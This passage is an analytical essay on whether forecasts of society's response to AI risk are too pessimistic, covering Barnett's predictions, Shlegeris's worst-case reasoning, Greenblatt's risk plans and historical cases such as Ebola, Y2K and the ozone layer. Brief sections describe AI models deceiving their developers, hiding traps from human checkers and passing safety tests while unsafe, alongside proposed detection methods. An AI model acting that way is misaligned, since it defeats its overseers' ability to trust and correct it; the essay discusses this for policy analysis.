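However, indifference is only part of Hobbhahn's story. In it, the public demands regulation of AI, as it did of banks after 2008. Governments respond with laws that improve their ratings but achieve almost nothing else. Lawmakers fear losing tax revenue because AI companies can easily move their headquarters abroad. AI safety also becomes part of the culture wars, so a bill that requires simple checks before a model's release ends up with provisions on inequality and autonomous weapons. These failures are much closer to the pessimists' mechanisms of competition and action on the wrong problem than to sleepwalking.

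Pessimism about several separate parts of society's response is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. An adequate response may need a worried public, a government strong enough to overrule companies, and well-aimed rules. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all three would occur together only about 34% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a frightened public strengthens governments, but if all three are needed, the response will fall short when any one is missing.

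Hobbhahn said he had low confidence in the exact scenario but thought it worth considering even if only 10% of it resembled reality. In April 2023 he added that he now expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030. That would leave governments less time to learn from each incident.

### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) used Hobbhahn's story as an example of what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Throughout writing on AI risk, he saw authors assume, usually without saying so, that society would ignore the danger unless a small group of researchers unexpectedly changed the course of events.

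Barnett thought the habit came from an older picture of takeoff. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement that has a few deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He expected the resulting jump in intelligence to take weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate AI in such a world, because AI would have no large visible effects until just before the end. By 2023, large companies were selling AI to millions of people, and Barnett considered the basement scenario very unlikely.

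Barnett also thought recent events had shown the assumption to be false. In 2023, leading scientists signed a statement that AI could cause extinction, and others called for a pause on training larger models. The US Congress held a hearing on AI risk, the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden issued an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. These responses came while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as more powerful systems spread, and to make them stricter as people grew more afraid of losing control.

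He gave three reasons:

- People think ahead, and they often take the advice of well-informed experts.
- AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives people time to study failures and demonstrate them.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing to care about.

Gradual progress is the most important of the three reasons, because experts and worried voters can do little without time to act. The reasons are a good reply to someone who thinks people won't notice the danger. They answer worries about competition much less well, since a government can notice a danger, care about it and still not act because a rival state won't.

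One commenter thought people in the field had underestimated governments because many of them were libertarians who distrusted the state, avoided politics, and saw AI risk as a purely technical problem. Another, who had described a similar bias in 2020, blamed a common error in judging other people. Someone who already understood in 2021 how much AI would change the world saw governments do nothing and concluded that they were incapable, when officials had not yet understood the evidence. Once officials understood it, they began to act, though not necessarily well. This explanation is persuasive for the years before 2023, but it applies less as officials become better informed.

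Harrison Durland, another commenter, agreed that events in late 2023 should change the minds of those who thought governments would do nothing useful, and named Nate Soares as one of them. But Durland wanted to know how often political talk leads to real action. Governments might delay the rules, water them down, or direct them at lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis. Durland's question was fair, because Barnett's evidence was mostly statements, meetings and an order that the next president could revoke.

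### Rules against deception

Barnett's most specific forecast concerns AI deception, a topic he chose because of an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Barnett had asked which policies Habryka still expected governments not to adopt, and Habryka named any system of tests that would work even on a model that was only pretending to share its developers' goals.

Barnett put the probability at 60–90% that the United States will adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He listed several methods that such rules might require:

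- testing a model rigorously inside a simulation
- altering its internal weights to make it "drunk", then questioning it
- asking a separate "lie detector" model to judge its answers
- examining its internal workings for hidden motives
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that one is honest and exposes the others

He also wrote a question on Manifold, a prediction market site, that set out the conditions, which makes his claim easier to check than most in the debate. But the range is wide, and even its upper end leaves a one in ten chance that no such rules will exist.

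Early evidence seemed to support him. Days after his post, a commenter pointed out that the UK government's new AI Safety Institute planned to develop tests for whether models could deceive their operators, although nobody had yet observed a model hiding its goals in this way. The commenter took this as proof that governments would worry about deception, and near proof that they would not settle for superficial tests. The first conclusion seems right, but the second was premature because a government can develop an excellent test without requiring any company to pass it.

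Even if Barnett's forecast comes true, the rules may not be enough. A law adopted in 2034 would satisfy the forecast but would be too late if a model capable of catastrophic deception arrived in 2030. Barnett did not claim that any of the listed methods would catch all deception. He expected regulators to tighten the rules as evidence accumulated that deception is hard to catch, for instance from researchers who deliberately build deceptive models. This would work if deception is easy to see in weaker models first, but if a model deceives well enough to pass the tests, the results will falsely reassure regulators.

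Barnett accepted that aggressive but poorly designed action might do little to reduce the chance of extinction. He also accepted that alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, could be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would suffice and governments would have to halt AI development worldwide. But he saw no strong evidence that alignment is that hard. Greg Colbourn, a commenter who considers catastrophe the default result of AGI, replied that he saw no strong evidence against it, and thought it worrying that a moratorium had been "off the table" at the UK summit. Barnett and Colbourn could agree about which laws governments will pass and still disagree about whether those laws are adequate, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

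### Too much regulation and too little safety

Barnett went further in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a series of short posts. He argued that society regulates most technologies too heavily, and he found it hard to name one that it clearly regulated too little. He expected that society would probably overregulate AI too, even if nobody from effective altruism intervened. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk.

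Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied by citing synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, the example Soares had used, as well as AI itself. He estimated about a 3% chance that someone would that year create an AI able to make AI research ten times faster. He thought even this small chance justified strict security rules because a foreign power might steal such a system. Barnett asked why Greenblatt thought the biological research needed more regulation.

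Even a record of overregulation would be weak evidence that society will respond adequately, because a law can be far too burdensome and still fail to prevent the harm. In 2023, Barnett gave the example of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which had strong support from both parties. It made it illegal to bypass digital locks on copyrighted material, even when no copying followed. Some critics say the ban discouraged research into cryptography and made computer systems less secure.

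Barnett rejected the prediction that governments would ignore AI and was more worried that they would adopt hasty, badly designed rules. But a badly aimed response is also a kind of under-response, so he is closer to the pessimists than his criticism of them suggests.

### What to work on if Barnett is right

Barnett argued that if substantial regulation is coming anyway, people who worry about AI should shift some of their effort from demanding it to improving it. In 2023 he recommended cautious, expert-guided policymaking rather than broad public campaigns. He thought the strictness of the first rules mattered less than whether governments could adjust them as they learned how hard alignment is.

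He also wanted people to ask which problems others would solve without their help. If governments will require tests for deception anyway, an extra researcher might do more good on a problem that will stay neglected. His example was value drift, the possibility that the goals of AI systems will change over long periods, even if they start out acceptable. He suggested that people overlook such problems because they do not expect anyone to solve even the easier ones.

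This advice depends on what "by default" means. Ulrik Horn, a commenter, suggested that governments had begun to act partly because organisations connected with effective altruism had spent years making the subject respectable. Another commenter agreed, and thought this work had made it easier for well-known scientists to voice their concerns openly. Barnett had argued that the timing suggested impressive new language models were the main cause.

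A forecaster who only wants a best estimate doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because a response affects the estimate regardless of who caused it. But campaigners deciding whether to stop do need to resolve it, because the response may weaken if they caused much of it and leave expecting it to continue.

Pushing for a response may be worthwhile even when one is likely, because the unlikely case of no response can still account for much of the total risk. Making that case less likely could be as valuable as improving the expected response. Barnett's advice is strongest if campaigners can do little to change the chance of regulation but a lot to improve its content.

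By 2024 Barnett was hesitant to push for any more regulation, because he expected the result to be too strict. He was also influenced by his other views, including that alignment will probably be fairly easy and that AI could greatly benefit people alive today. He has since co-founded an AI start-up, and he says the case for slowing AI down relies on questionable empirical assumptions. Someone who shares his confidence that governments will act, but thinks alignment is hard, could reasonably campaign for strict rules because governments are likely to listen.

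## Planning for a poor response without predicting one

A person can expect governments to respond well to AI and still prepare for them to respond badly. Much AI safety research takes this approach, which outsiders can mistake for pessimism. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) listed the reasons researchers give for assuming that things will go as badly as they can. He thought people often confused these reasons with one another.

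Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, credits Mary Phuong with two questions for sorting the reasons on the list. When should you believe that things will go badly, because they really will? And when should you focus your efforts on the possible futures, or "worlds", in which they do? Only reasons for belief belong in a forecast, because reasons for focus affect only what someone works on and can apply even when a bad outcome is unlikely.

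### Reasons to believe that things will go badly

An opponent who is looking for your mistakes is one good reason to expect the worst. Suppose a developer has built an AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, and ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably come up with a trap that they miss. Only a small share of its possible actions would be disastrous, but that hardly matters because the AI is searching for those actions.

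Things can also go badly without an opponent, if most of the possible results are bad. Some researchers argue that most of the models a training process could produce would have the wrong goals. Training doesn't select for harmful models, though, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half the models it might produce had acceptable goals, humanity would have about a 50% chance of getting one of them. Shlegeris had been confusing a process that searches for bad results with one that often produces them.

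Society mostly resembles the training process. Voters, ministers and company boards don't search for the most harmful response to AI, and they don't choose one at random either. Many possible laws would be useless, but counting them does little to predict which laws will pass. A forecaster has to estimate how often governments respond badly to dangers like this one, not just show that they could.

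Some parts of society's response to AI risk have opponents. A company's lawyers may look for the cheapest way around a new law, and a deceptive model may pass a safety test without being safe. People who draft laws and tests should therefore write them carefully, on the assumption that someone will find the weakest point. But this is not evidence that legislators will reject a law, or that they will leave a gap open once someone has used it.

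The last reason for belief, which Shlegeris takes from Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about one's own plans. This partly applies to society, since campaigners probably expect their bills to pass sooner than they will. Sleepwalk bias pushes the other way, because it leads people to underestimate what everyone else will do. A campaign group could easily make both errors, overestimating its own bill's prospects and underestimating what ministers and insurers will do without its help.

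### Reasons to focus on bad outcomes

The inventors of public key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They knew that most messages have no eavesdropper. But a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in every easier case, and if no such method had existed, they would have learned that private communication required keeping eavesdroppers out.

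Shlegeris says that alignment researchers make pessimistic assumptions for the same reason. Many of them look for safety methods that a company could use without falling behind its rivals. Such methods would work even if countries and companies never agreed to slow down, but he says much of the motivation "isn't the belief that there will be literally no useful global coordination ...". Someone who read only the resulting research could easily mistake its starting assumption for a forecast.

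This reason applies less well to society. A cipher that defeats a constant eavesdropper still works when nobody is listening, but a plan that assumes weak governments may not work under strong ones. For example, a plan that depends on a few concerned employees inside an AI company would be of little use if the government took over the company's research.

A plan for a poor response may also need some response beforehand. Shlegeris mentions similar reasoning about pandemics in Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *Peak defense vs trough defense in biosecurity*. One commenter there concluded that planners who care most about survival should make sure that a vaccine or other countermeasure exists at all, and that people could produce, store and administer it with broken supply chains and too few medical staff. Another thought that respirators, available for decades, would stop the worst pandemics, but worried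 that governments and individuals would not buy them and practise using them in time.

Shlegeris calls another reason "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. Sometimes a good outcome requires many things to go right, and each could fail in some strange way. He doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he guesses that there are 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one happened. Murphyjitsu is mainly a reason to work on unlikely failures, but a forecast should include their combined probability. Murphyjitsu matters less for laws, because one failure is seldom final. A bill that fails in one parliament may pass in the next, if there is time.

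Shlegeris suggests how to reply to someone who calls a scenario far-fetched, and his replies are a useful test of what a pessimist means. Pessimists who believe the scenario will happen should defend its probability. Those who focus on it for other reasons can agree that it is surprisingly bad and explain why it is still worth working on. Someone who says "assume governments will do nothing" but won't give a probability is probably planning rather than predicting.

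### Where extra effort does the most good

Shlegeris's remaining reason for focus is mathematical. He supposes that the chance of success depends on the gap between how much progress people make on safety and how hard the problem is, and that it follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If x is progress, d is difficulty and p is the risk of catastrophe, then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(x − d))

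Each unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so a small amount of progress reduces the risk, p, by an amount proportional to p(1−p). This product is largest, at 0.25, when the risk is 50%. It is only about 0.01 when the risk is 1% or 99%, so the same work then reduces the risk by about 1/25 as much.

To decide where to work, a planner takes each world and multiplies p(1−p) by that world's probability. As an invented example, suppose society has a 70% chance of responding strongly, leaving a 5% risk, and a 30% chance of responding weakly, leaving a 50% risk. The last column of the table shows, for each world, how far the total risk would fall if someone's work doubled the odds of success in that world alone.

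| World | Probability | Risk p | Probability × p(1−p) | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 70% | 5% | 0.033 | 1.7 points |
| Weak response | 30% | 50% | 0.075 | 5.0 points |
| Weak response, nearly hopeless | 30% | 99% | 0.003 | 0.3 points |

If the risk in the weak-response world is 50%, work aimed at that world does more than twice as much good as work aimed at the strong-response world, even though a strong response is more than twice as likely. The planner should therefore prepare for a weak response while still telling people that a strong one is more likely.

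The advice reverses in the third row. If a weak response would leave a 99% risk, a planner can do hardly anything in that world and should prepare for a strong response, even though the forecast of total risk has risen from 18.5% to about 33%. With these numbers, the weak-response world is the better target only if its risk is between about 13% and 87%.

The logistic curve comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a dialogue about a start-up that builds trading drones and has given no serious thought to security. An investor argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. A security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, some polite advice might cut them to 200,000 to 1, but both round to a 0.0% chance. A project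 that started with a 15% chance could well be worth improving.

Shlegeris concludes that people who put the risk below 50% should work on worlds worse than they expect, and people who put it above 50% should work on better ones. For example, a pessimist might give a weak response an 80% chance and think it would leave a 99% risk, while a strong response would leave a 50% risk. By the same calculation, this person's work does about six times as much good in the world with the strong response. This is one reason it may be sensible for people who expect a weak government response to spend their careers preparing for a strong one.

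The formula assumes that a given effort improves the odds equally in every world, which is often false. An idea that needs a cooperative government may achieve nothing without one. If nearly everyone already works on the 50% world, an extra person may make progress more easily on another. Some work, such as training researchers, helps in almost any world.

It also treats the probability of each response as fixed. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from a weak response to a strong one lowers the total risk by 0.45 points, or by 0.94 points if a weak response is nearly hopeless. So the less a planner could achieve after a weak response, the more reason there is to try to prevent one.

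Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, applies similar reasoning to real estimates. He sorts plans by the political will available and estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% with the most (Plan A) and 75% with almost none (Plan E). By the formula, the same small improvement in the odds does nearly three times as much good at 75% as at 7%. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on the intermediate Plans C and D. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for reducing the risk. In Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, so the priority is to create political will.

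Shlegeris himself later described a world much like Plan D in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). In it, about ten people at an AI company worry seriously about misaligned AI, while the company as a whole expresses concern but does little. He thinks this scenario is worth planning for because it is fairly likely if powerful AI arrives soon, and because a good plan could substantially improve the outcome. The first reason is a forecast, not merely a cautious assumption, so it needs evidence about how AI companies behave.

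### Caution without an inflated probability

Planners don't need to raise their estimate of a danger to make people take it seriously, though they sometimes do. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, is greater than the burden of taking it.

Suppose a disaster would cost £1 billion, and a safeguard that fully prevents it costs £20 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 2% chance of happening. A government that puts the chance at 5% should buy it, even though it thinks the disaster is unlikely, because the expected saving is £50 million. If the safeguard works only half the time, the expected saving falls to £25 million, which is still slightly more than the safeguard costs.

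Now suppose three officials handle the estimate in turn and each doubles it to be safe, so the minister receives a figure of 40%. The decision about the £20 million safeguard does not change, but a £300 million programme now looks worthwhile too. At the true figure of 5%, the government would be spending £300 million to save an expected £50 million. The £250 million difference could have paid for a dozen £20 million safeguards against other dangers.

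People have good reason to lean towards caution when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A traveller who expects a 40-minute journey to the airport might allow 90 minutes, because missing a flight is much worse than waiting for one. The traveller still expects the journey to take 40 minutes, and would mislead a friend who was only going there for a coffee by saying that it takes 90. Legislators, insurers and researchers face different consequences if they are wrong about AI risk, so no single margin of safety suits them all. An unbiased forecast lets each of them add a suitable margin without the risk of adding it to a forecast that already includes one. Exaggeration can also change how people respond to the next warning.

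If the possible loss is human extinction, the rule justifies almost any precaution, even if the probability is small. This removes the need to exaggerate, but it also makes the rule less useful, since a planner cannot take every precaution. Some precautions would also increase the risk in other ways, for instance by slowing careful developers while careless ones catch up. The planner therefore has to compare precautions, which requires accurate probabilities.

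### Preparing for a sudden burst of political will

A planner can also prepare for governments to become much more willing to act. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on AI policy, draws on the economist Milton Friedman's view that only a crisis produces real change. In a crisis, he wrote, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The essay expresses about 90% confidence in this account, but also doubt that a crisis is always necessary.

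The political scientist John Kingdon called such an opportunity a policy window. According to gabsherm's summary of his theory in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, windows are short and hard to predict, and the most influential groups are those that already have detailed proposals and the contacts to get them heard.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from a London think tank on international affairs, recommends drafting AI treaties before a crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States had led the drafting of such an amendment years earlier, so negotiators could move quickly once governments were willing. Chatham House wants countries to agree in advance on the main obligations and how to enforce them, and to write agreements in separate parts that can be matched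 to the crisis. It also proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to court oversight. These would let a government quickly demand data from a company or temporarily restrict an AI system.

Kigali shows that a draft can save time when a chance to use it arises, but not how often such chances arise. Governments hold many drafts they have never used. Still, the effort of drafting a treaty is small compared with the harm from a botched response, so by the cost-loss rule even a modest chance of using the draft may justify writing one.

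Dave Kasten's *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026) proposes more practical preparation. The title refers to the last weeks before COVID-19 became the most important issue in the world. Kasten noticed that many people who expected AGI within two or three years had no plan for such a moment beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew. He thinks officials in a crisis have no time to think and fall back on what they already know, as the central banker Ben Bernanke did in 2008 after a career studying financial panics. Kasten wants every AI policy organisation to list specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update the list twice a year. Some readers told him that this kind of planning had helped them respond to a smaller incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

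The commenters on Kasten's post were less sure that a crisis would give people much power to act. One said that the United States had not had a truly open policy window in their lifetime. In 2008 economists called for a much larger stimulus than the government passed, and in 2020 officials removed only some of the obstacles to faster vaccines. Another imagined a wave of hacking with a freely available AI model, but did not know how governments would respond. Someone replied that politicians would probably ban such models, and that this would distract from misaligned AI. A list of tasks for that crisis would therefore need to include ways to widen the response beyond hacking.

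It is also hard to know when a policy window is open. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. He said the company had changed its position because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) also describes a brief window, which it attributes to Anthropic's model Fable 5, but says policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks. If both are right, people who planned to wait for a crisis before drafting their proposals have already lost time.

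Some preparations are useful whether the response turns out strong or weak. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock advise governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their ability to act later. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (2026), Miles Brundage plans for a response between strong and weak. He thinks the United States lost valuable time in 2025 and can now at best remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort it would have made if it had started earlier. The more ambitious scenario *AI 2040* sets out a plan for a good response.

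### Playing to your outs

People who expect to lose have a further reason to prepare for good luck. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will usually lose. The player does better to work out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and to play as if one of them will come, while knowing that it probably won't.

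Ladish was replying to Yudkowsky, who had suggested that people try to help humanity "die with dignity", meaning raise its log odds of survival. Ladish agreed with the strategy but thought the name was demoralising. For AI governance, an out might be a policy that slows the race between developers and gives researchers more time.

His commenters pointed out that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. People who believe they have found the only out may take reckless risks for it and spoil other outs they never noticed. One out may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary sensible work would be better than a gamble. Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, because they would choose different outs and get in each other's way.

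### How each approach goes wrong

Planning for the worst is most likely to go wrong when planners start to believe their own assumption. A team that spends years designing for a world without regulation may stop noticing new laws and start presenting the assumption to journalists as a forecast. The UK risk register avoids this by stating the likelihood of each scenario separately, and AI researchers could do the same in a sentence.

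A plan for bad conditions can also make them seem acceptable. In *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris admitted that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover is. He had once estimated a much higher chance, and he spent much of his time arguing with more pessimistic people, so 10–20% had come to feel low. A company could make a similar mistake by treating a plan meant for indifferent managers as good enough when its managers could still choose to do better.

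People who plan for a good response are more likely to assume too much. Ladish warns against "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that people adopt because their plans would fail without them. For example, a plan might assume that governments will agree on a treaty, companies will obey it and inspectors will detect cheating. The plan fails if any one of these assumptions is false. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) makes a related criticism of the many safety strategies in which government leads, and cites the conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic as a reason for doubt.

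Timing is difficult too. Kasten warns that campaigners who declare a crisis too early will damage the credibility of everyone else in the field. He expects fear of this to make most campaigners start later than they should.

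## How past warnings of disaster turned out

If Schubert is right that people underestimate how far society will act, then past forecasts of disaster should often have been too pessimistic because someone acted. To test this on a past case, we need to know what response the forecaster assumed. Some of the best-known examples of excessive pessimism were conditional forecasts or warnings from people who hoped to prompt action.

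### Ebola in West Africa

In the summer of 2014, Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after adjusting for unreported cases. The figures got a great deal of attention because they came from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By November 2015, when the epidemic was nearly over, those two countries and Guinea had recorded just over 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths.

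The Ebola projection assumed no additional interventions and no change in behaviour, such as safer burials. The paper also modelled a strong response, in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited transmission by late December. The epidemic would then be almost over by 20 January. Each month's delay in reaching that level would roughly triple daily cases at the peak. Governments had just promised to pay for such measures, and Martin Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the measures took effect. Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted* quotes Meltzer as saying of the projections that "we very much hoped that we would be wrong".

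The CDC's figure of 550,000 Ebola cases was a forecast of what would happen without further intervention, so the much lower final count does not show that the CDC expected society to under-respond. Only people who read the figure as a best estimate wrongly assumed that it would.

It is harder to say how much of the gap came from the response. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that American officials used the projection when they recommended a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. A CDC analysis estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia in less than six weeks in autumn 2014, and each of those cases would have led to others.

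But the models were also poor. Aaron King, an ecologist quoted in University of Michigan's *Faulty modeling studies led to overstated predictions of Ebola outbreak* (2015), agreed that the forecasts had rightly alerted the world, but said that most of them came from "appealingly simple" models and proved too high. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien et al.) reviewed 66 studies. Of 22 models that assumed no new measures, 18 overestimated the number of cases. The average error grew by 29% with each extra week forecast, and it was 90% lower in models with a term that restrained growth. Such a term can represent frightened people keeping their distance, new treatment units, or the fact that most people meet the same few others every week, so the review can't separate the effect of the response from the effect of bad modelling.

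The results for each country complicate the story further. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original projections with the cases reported by 27 December 2014:

| Country | Projected with no new response | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

Sierra Leone did worse than its no-response projection, even though it also received help. In Liberia, weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before the CDC had published the projection and before most of the aid arrived, so something else must have started the decline. Liberians may have changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, earlier control measures may have started to work, or the model may have been wrong about how long the growth would last. Only the first two explanations would be evidence of sleepwalk bias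 in someone who took 226,000 as a best estimate.

### Nuclear weapons

In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25. By 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear device and Israel had probably built one without testing it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

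People who quote Kennedy's numbers tend to leave out his words "unless we are successful". A reporter had asked whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests, and he was explaining why he would keep trying. Negotiators partly succeeded. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

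Between the two treaties, the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It also thought other countries were unlikely to forgo these weapons indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, but nearly all the other countries abstained. The committee's experts seem to have been too pessimistic on this point.

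Nobody knows how many nuclear powers there would have been without the treaties. American alliances gave some countries less reason to build a bomb, and others that could have built one may never have wanted to. Kennedy was expressing a fear and did not explain how he arrived at his numbers. The outcome could still get worse. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes a weakening non-proliferation system, in which three review conferences in a row have ended without an agreed document.

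### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The first version required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, which would not have been enough. Governments then strengthened it several times until it banned almost all CFC production. Every country has ratified it, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. According to a UN estimate cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), action since 1987 will have prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

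This is the clearest case of a serious danger that people averted by acting. Scientists understand the chemistry and can measure the gases, so they can show that the danger was real. They are much less able to do this for Ebola or nuclear weapons.

The conditions for a treaty were also unusually good. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest could sell substitutes. The gases were useful but not central to any country's economy or defence. Even so, 13 years passed between the warning and the treaty. The response was adequate only because the damage built up slowly enough for governments to correct a weak first attempt.

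### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might read the year as 1900. Forecasts, most of which described what would happen if systems were not repaired, ranged from wrong bills to failing power grids. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on repairs, and very little went wrong. For a few days, the Pentagon could not process all the data from its spy satellites. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated more than 150 pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

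People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and many small businesses did far less than the United States and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on computers, benefited from corrected software made elsewhere, and could start late because others had already found out which systems mattered.

The lack of trouble in places that did little is good evidence that ordinary office equipment was never very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about banks and telephone networks, because nearly all of those had been repaired. Some of the money probably prevented serious failures and some was probably wasted, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the proportions.

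The Year 2000 problem was also easy to act on. Everybody knew the deadline, any organisation could test its own computers by moving the clock forward, and one that skipped the repairs would suffer much of the damage itself.

### Pandemics before 2020

Warnings about pandemics were plentiful and accurate. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, said that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Governments had heard similar warnings since the SARS outbreak of 2003. The United States used up many of the masks in its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. COVID-19 caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate.

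Before Covid-19, some experts had recorded how well they expected countries to cope. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated the United States the best prepared country in the world and the United Kingdom the second best, though it rated no country as fully prepared. Both countries went on to have more Covid-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. This was the opposite of sleepwalk bias, since experts had expected a better response than people got.

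Once Covid-19 had arrived, governments closed much of the economy, spent trillions of dollars and paid for vaccines that were ready within a year. They had neglected prevention earlier, when it would have been cheap.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) offers an explanation for this pattern. The study compared American election results with disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness beforehand. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to wait. The study also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that preparedness received only 3% of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010.

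In a study described by Route Fifty, voters seemed to oppose spending on disaster prevention mainly because they lacked information about its advantages over relief, not because they had never lived through a disaster. Since experience alone did not seem to make the difference, a warning shot from AI may not be enough to produce lasting prevention. Explaining the case for prevention in advance looks more promising.

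These findings may not carry over fully to the worst AI risks, since nobody can expect relief after extinction.

### Newfoundland cod

For centuries, the cod off Newfoundland supported one of the richest fisheries in the world. During the 1980s, fishermen working close to shore reported catching fewer and smaller fish. Government scientists were more optimistic, partly because the large trawlers further out were still catching plenty. The trawlers had become very good at finding the dense schools that remained, so their catches stayed high while the total number of fish fell.

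By 1989 fisheries scientists had realised that they had badly overestimated the stock of northern cod off Newfoundland. Canada's own fishing rules implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set it at 235,000 to protect jobs. In July 1992 it had to close the fishery. The stock had fallen to roughly 1% of its earlier size, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The ban lasted until 2024, when the government allowed a small commercial catch again.

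Canada did respond to the decline of its northern cod, with quotas, scientific surveys and finally a complete ban on fishing. Before 1989, the danger was uncertain and the measures were too small, mainly because of poor measurement. After that, ministers had the information but acted too late. They chose to spare the industry an immediate loss, which led to a much larger one three years later.

### Climate change

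Much of the argument about climate forecasts concerns one pathway, RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising steeply and the world warms by more than 4°C by 2100. Researchers designed it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). In the *Nature* commentary *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating this worst case as the most likely outcome.

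A forecast that wrongly assumes society won't respond may frighten people and also mislead them about how hard the problem is to solve. According to Scientific American, one concern was that unrealistic scenarios could make the goals of the Paris climate agreement look harder to reach than they are.

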